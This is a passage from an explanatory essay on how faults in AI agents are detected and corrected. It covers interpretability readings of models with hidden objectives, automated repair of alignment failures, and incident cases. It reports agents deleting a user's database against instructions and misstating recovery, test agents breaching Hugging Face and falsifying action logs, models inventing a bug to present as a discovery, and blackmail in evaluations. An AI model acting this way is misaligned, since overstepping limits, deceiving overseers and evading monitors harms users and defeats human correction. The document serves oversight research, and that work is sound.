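The researchers also applied the lens to the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. This goes further than the adapter that Shenoy and colleagues attached to a similar model, which described some of the model's biases but never the aim behind them. However, the researchers knew the objective and searched for those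 two words. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have seen them in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and would have had to realise that they mattered.

In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary coding requests. It showed almost none in a clean version of the model. But much of the signal was already there after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. So the words may show only that a model has absorbed ideas about cheating, not that it cheats. The experiment also had only one clean version, so it can't show how often the lens would flag models that don't cheat.

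One example from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 closely resembles the billing case. After failing to find a bug in an operating system's code, as asked, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text contained any word suggesting deception. The billing agent's activations might similarly show "fake" next to an invented date. But this is a single striking case and gives no detection rate.

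The lens also misses most of what happens in a network. The patterns it can read account for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations at any layer, although they disproportionately affect what the model reports. The researchers warn that a bad habit, if practised enough, might bypass these patterns. If the billing agent fills in missing dates as automatically as it completes a sentence, "fake" may never appear.

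### Checking a reading when nobody knows the answer

An activation explainer is very similar to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined for the vault, so its training could produce either a translator or a simulator. One version of this problem already makes explainers hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an explainer may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. If the billing agent has written "all dates transferred", the explainer could report that they were, even if the activations clearly showed otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues' test with fictional people partly rules this out. The prompt contained only a name, so the explainer couldn't have found the person's favourite food in the text, but they could score its answer only because they had invented the people.

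The J-lens avoids part of the problem because nobody trains it to give answers that an evaluator would accept. Its output still needs interpretation, though. In tests of Claude models, "fake" appeared when a model was fabricating a bug, when it recognised planted search results, and when it suspected a whole scenario was artificial. The researchers could tell these apart because they knew what was happening in each case.

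Changing a model's activations provides some evidence even when nobody knows the hidden truth. In a test where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in 180 attempts, and 71 percent of the time it said that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned being tested only 3 percent of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 cases. This is good evidence that the patterns influenced its behaviour and that it had refrained from blackmail partly because it recognised the test. It doesn't show that an overseer can trust a reading of the activations on every question. If suppressing the pattern for "fake" changed how the billing agent handled dates, the engineer would know that the pattern mattered, but not which dates were invented.

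As with the agent's own reports, an overseer can check a probe or explainer reading that points to a particular fault, but she has to trust one that shows no fault. To trust it, she has to know how often the tool misses faults like the one she fears, including faults nobody has found before. She can measure this for planted faults, but to apply the result to unknown ones, she has to assume that they leave similar traces. Without solving ELK, she can use these tools to generate suspicions but not to guarantee that nothing is hidden.

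### Repairing ten known faults

Finding one instance of a fault is useful only if somebody can repair the others. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could make such repairs. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty, and assigned each to a small open model. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

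Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

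The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for exploiting the way a task is scored. For deception it was 82 percent. If a model gave honest answers 40 percent of the time on one benchmark, closing 82 percent of the gap would raise that to about 89 percent. For concealing uncertainty, which is closest to what the billing agent did, the agents closed 39 percent of the gap, which would raise the same 40 percent to only about 63 percent.

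For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. An automated auditor that held conversations with the repaired models found less of the target behaviour in almost every comparison. These results partly answer Gillen's worry that training against examples of bad behaviour only teaches a system to pass the tests, although Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training.

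They also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On all seven failures the researchers addressed, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

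In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the safety gap on an automated audit covering all ten failures. Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released model. A less capable model can therefore help repair a more capable one when it has a reliable way to measure the faults.

### Whether finding a fault is harder than fixing it

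These results might suggest that finding faults is now harder than repairing them. Anthropic argued similarly, based on earlier work with automated researchers, that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues say unknown and rare failures are an obstacle because the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. They also contrast their ten failures, which people can already measure, with tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, where people can't easily judge success.

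But the study didn't measure how hard it is to find a fault, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that other researchers had already discovered, defined and learned to score. The results also don't show that known faults are easy to fix. Sycophancy has been a familiar problem for years, and the best method still left 74 percent of the gap. The evidence better supports the claim that agents can make rapid progress on a fault once somebody can measure it repeatedly.

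Once someone notices a fault, measuring it can be easy or hard. When the engineer discovers one invented date, she can build a test from invoices with known dates, so most of her work was finding the fault. A manager who suspects that an AI agent plans to keep a password after it is replaced can't collect hundreds of cases in which she knows what the agent secretly intends. Training the agent until it says the right thing might change only what it says. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation, but they list this as future research.

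Developers could ask AI agents to search for unknown faults as well as repair known ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that on tasks people can't supervise well, the agents' research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Training pressure tends to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported method. However, the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and benchmarks provided an independent score. Agents searching for faults that no benchmark covers might try harder to escape detection, and there might be no independent score to check their work against.

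Using several agents helps less if they share weights and training data, because their mistakes are then less likely to be independent. The same is true of one system's answers to twenty wordings of a question. Three copies of a model with the same blind spots could all miss the same invented dates and report no problems to the engineer.

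## How faults in deployed systems were found and corrected

In each of these experiments, someone had chosen or planted the fault. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance what the faults are, and one may go on for weeks before anyone suspects it. To see whether people have needed honest self-reports in practice, we can ask who noticed the fault in each known case, how long that took, what part the system's own account played, and what people did about it.

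Only one of the main cases involved a product that customers were using. The others involved models under test whose actions affected outside companies. Those cases were closer to deployment than the experiments, although the developers had switched off some safeguards that customers' versions have.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from users' descriptions. He had told it to change nothing for the time being, but it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that when he questioned the agent, it admitted acting without permission. It also told him, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

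The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because an owner who believes his data is gone for good may stop looking for a backup. SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded, described the answer as deception, but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If the agent didn't know it could restore the data, its answer may have been honest but wrong. The agent also claimed to have panicked when its queries came back empty, and Lemkin had no way to check that.

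Replit didn't need to settle whether the agent had been ignorant or dishonest before separating the databases that agents use during development from the live ones, which protects customers' data in either case. It also improved its tools for restoring data and gave the agent the missing documentation, though the documentation helps only if ignorance was the problem. The agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr pointed out that customers still had no reliable way to enforce a freeze. Replit's changes limited the damage an agent could do by disobeying, but it isn't clear that they made the agent more likely to follow instructions.

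Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than a hundred hours, so he was well placed to notice problems. According to TechTarget, he complained on 17 July that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and reports. Replit's chief executive responded to his posts on 20 July.

### Warnings that nobody connected

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems led it to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. Willison recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke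 the credentials and learned that it had already done so.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. It writes in its technical report on the incident that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff investigated and found that agents in a test of hacking ability were using a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

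About eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the discovery on 20 July. The important facts weren't latent in ELK's sense in that time, because people at OpenAI could observe them and some had. OpenAI lacked someone who had put the observations together and had reason to treat them as urgent. A solution to ELK might have helped by stating plainly what the agents were doing, but the staff who decided not to stop the test already knew about the message board.

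OpenAI also tried a repair before it understood the problem. When the agents' activity brought down an internal server on 4 July, responders replaced the server with a clean copy, which removed the agents' message board, and closed the route the agents had used to take control. Testing resumed on 7 July. The repair had not changed the agents' tendency to build message boards, and by the next day agents had set up a new one by a different method. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that board.

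OpenAI learned more about that tendency later by examining training records and results. No model has solved any of 198 tasks in the 898-task test, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI could make both findings without asking an agent to explain itself, and both suggest things to change.

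### What the agents reported

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

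The agents could have prevented the attack without being very honest if their decisions to report had been independent. If each of the 1,200 had had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, independent of the others, the chance of at least one alert would have been 1 − 0.99^1200, or more than 99.999 percent. But about 95 percent of the agents were copies of the same model, so whatever kept one of them silent probably kept the others silent too.

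The agents' chains of thought were much more informative. Many agents wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task and then joined it anyway. They also worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, because they expected an automated grader to check how they had got their answers. A grader with the full transcript could have read their reasoning too, but METR found that they didn't seem interested in falsifying it. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that the agents may have lacked interest because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought.

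The best account of the agents' motives came from text they apparently weren't writing for a reader. This supports the case for partial transparency, but that support is fragile, because agents that expected people to read their reasoning might write something else.

The records of actions were less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case it noticed was a small and obvious test. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different runs or different logs, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. An overseer who relies on a log instead of the agent's word has to make sure that the agent can't edit the log.

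The investigators also had to trust an AI system. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had attached an innocuous description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies in the analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

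OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to events up to 13 July and excluded its own response, so the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Three breaches that a search uncovered

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July. PBS reported that the earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the access.

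According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were affected. A random check of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day or so because it had learned from another company's accident what to look for. The engineer with the billing agent would be in a similar position if a competitor announced that its own agent had been inventing dates.

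People were partly at fault because they had left the test environments open to the internet while telling the models that the scenario was fictional. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once they had evidence that the targets were real. Closing off the internet would prevent a repeat of these incidents, but it wouldn't change how a model behaves when it realises that it is affecting real people. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further by temporarily halting training, strengthening security protocols and making organisational changes.

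### How people found the faults and what they did

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | The system's own account | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | The user | Replit responded within days | It admitted the deletion when asked, but was wrong about recovery | The user restored the data, and Replit separated live databases from development |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days from the start of the breach until OpenAI made the connection, and about eight weeks from the first internal sighting | No agent alerted a human, but chains of thought helped investigators afterwards | OpenAI blocked the test, shut down the main model and stopped training it |
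| Claude models in Anthropic's tests, April to July 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic searched transcripts of the runs | Anthropic stopped cybersecurity evaluations, halted training for a time and tightened security |

None of these corrections depended on a system honestly reporting its fault. OpenAI ended the runs, disabled the test and locked away copies of the model without the agents' help. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model that had driven the attack and the models derived from it. A developer needs evidence of a fault to make that decision, but the model doesn't have to acknowledge the fault.

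People were much worse at finding the faults. A customer, a victim or another company's disclosure helped reveal the fault in every case in the table. Discovery could also be slow. OpenAI did not learn until August 2026 that its agents had accessed Australia's Medicare portal in June. These cases fit the premise that overseers can correct only the faults they know about, but count against the claim that overseers can learn of faults only from the system itself.

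OpenAI has since tried to make better use of its imperfect evidence. It is extending automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing, and the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Pausing work without a diagnosis will sometimes stop harmless work.

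OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and acknowledges that hindsight helped it recognise this behaviour. The estimate doesn't show how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

### The cases that nobody noticed

Only faults that somebody noticed can appear in the table. Suppose that AI agents have 100 serious faults, half of them conspicuous and half quiet, and that people discover 45 of the conspicuous faults and 5 of the quiet ones. If developers repair every fault they learn about, the public record will show 50 corrections out of 50, although half of the original faults remain.

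The recorded delays are misleading for the same reason. If a fault that began in April 2026 takes two years to discover, it won't enter the record until 2028. Until then, any average of the known delays will leave it out and make discovery look faster than it is.

Most of the known cases were easy to notice, such as an emptied database or a server that stopped working. The four hundred invented invoice dates would cause neither problem, so the engineer might never find them. If she did, she would probably correct them without reporting them publicly.

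Anthropic's review is more informative than the other cases because it covered a large set of runs, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It shows that victims can miss a breach. But it could find only incidents that left recognisable traces in the transcripts.

Developers could estimate how many faults they are missing by having two teams search the same runs independently. Suppose the first team finds 10 incidents, the second finds 8, and 4 are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 40 percent of all incidents. Its 8 would then be 40 percent of about 20, and since the teams found 14 between them, about 6 would remain. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. If some are hard for both teams to find, the true number is higher than the estimate, and a fault that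 neither team could recognise wouldn't affect the estimate.

Such estimates require companies to record incidents consistently. According to The Decoder, METR has asked them to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by outsiders. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the famous cases are a small part even of the incidents people have noticed.

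### What developers ask models to disclose

Developers' written rules now ask models to volunteer much of this information. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to be open with the people it works for about its motivations, reasoning and anything relevant to safety. It also asks Claude to report any rogue behaviour it knows about, whether its own or another AI's, even if nobody has asked. OpenAI's Model Spec treats deliberately withholding information as misleading if the information would materially change the user's understanding. It also asks a model to disclose behaviour it suspects conflicts with the letter or spirit of its instructions.

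These rules go further than the 2015 conditions for corrigibility and are closer to Christiano's broad definition. A billing agent that followed them would tell the engineer about the invented dates, provided it knew it had invented them and recognised that she would want to know.

A written rule doesn't show that a model follows it. Developers can train and test a model on disclosures they can check, but the problem of disclosures they can't check remains. The rule does help an overseer who discovers that a model stayed silent. If the model had a duty to report other agents' misconduct, its silence is itself a fault, and she can correct it even if the misconduct did no damage.

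An agent with a duty to report also needs someone to report to. One agent in the Hugging Face incident considered notifying people but concluded that there was no user to notify. Giving agents a channel for such reports would take little effort. It would also make their silence easier to interpret, since an agent that ignores an obvious channel has less excuse than one that can't find any.

OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions, capabilities, uncertainty and potential failures. Its long plan also includes stronger isolation, more monitoring and faster ways to stop a test. OpenAI apparently wants honest reports but doesn't intend to depend on them. That seems sensible, because about 1,200 agents have just failed to give honest reports.

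### Whether the same methods will work on more capable systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were easy to investigate for several reasons that may not last. They and the other agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and many described their deceptions openly in their reasoning. METR found that they tried hard to fool an automated grader but only rarely and weakly considered how to avoid detection by people. A system that paid more attention to its human overseers could leave much less evidence. GPT-6 Astra, released two months after the attack, already writes less revealing reasoning than its predecessor.

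The amount of material is also growing faster than people's capacity to read it. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to examine one week of activity, and they still had to accept much AI analysis that they couldn't verify. If overseers need AI systems to search other AI systems' records, they will want some assurance that those systems report honestly. This partly restores the dependence on self-reports that the search was meant to avoid.

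Stopping a system may also undo less of what it has done. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to an internal system. OpenAI then had to shut down the agents and rebuild the affected systems. Once agents have copied private data, nobody can make it secret again, whereas Replit's customer could restore his database.

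Overseers are also improving, partly because of these incidents. Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had found breaches that had gone undetected for up to three months. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could reduce agents' attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the rate in the test configuration. OpenAI designed these measures for a kind of misbehaviour it already knew about and tested them on models whose misbehaviour it could recognise.
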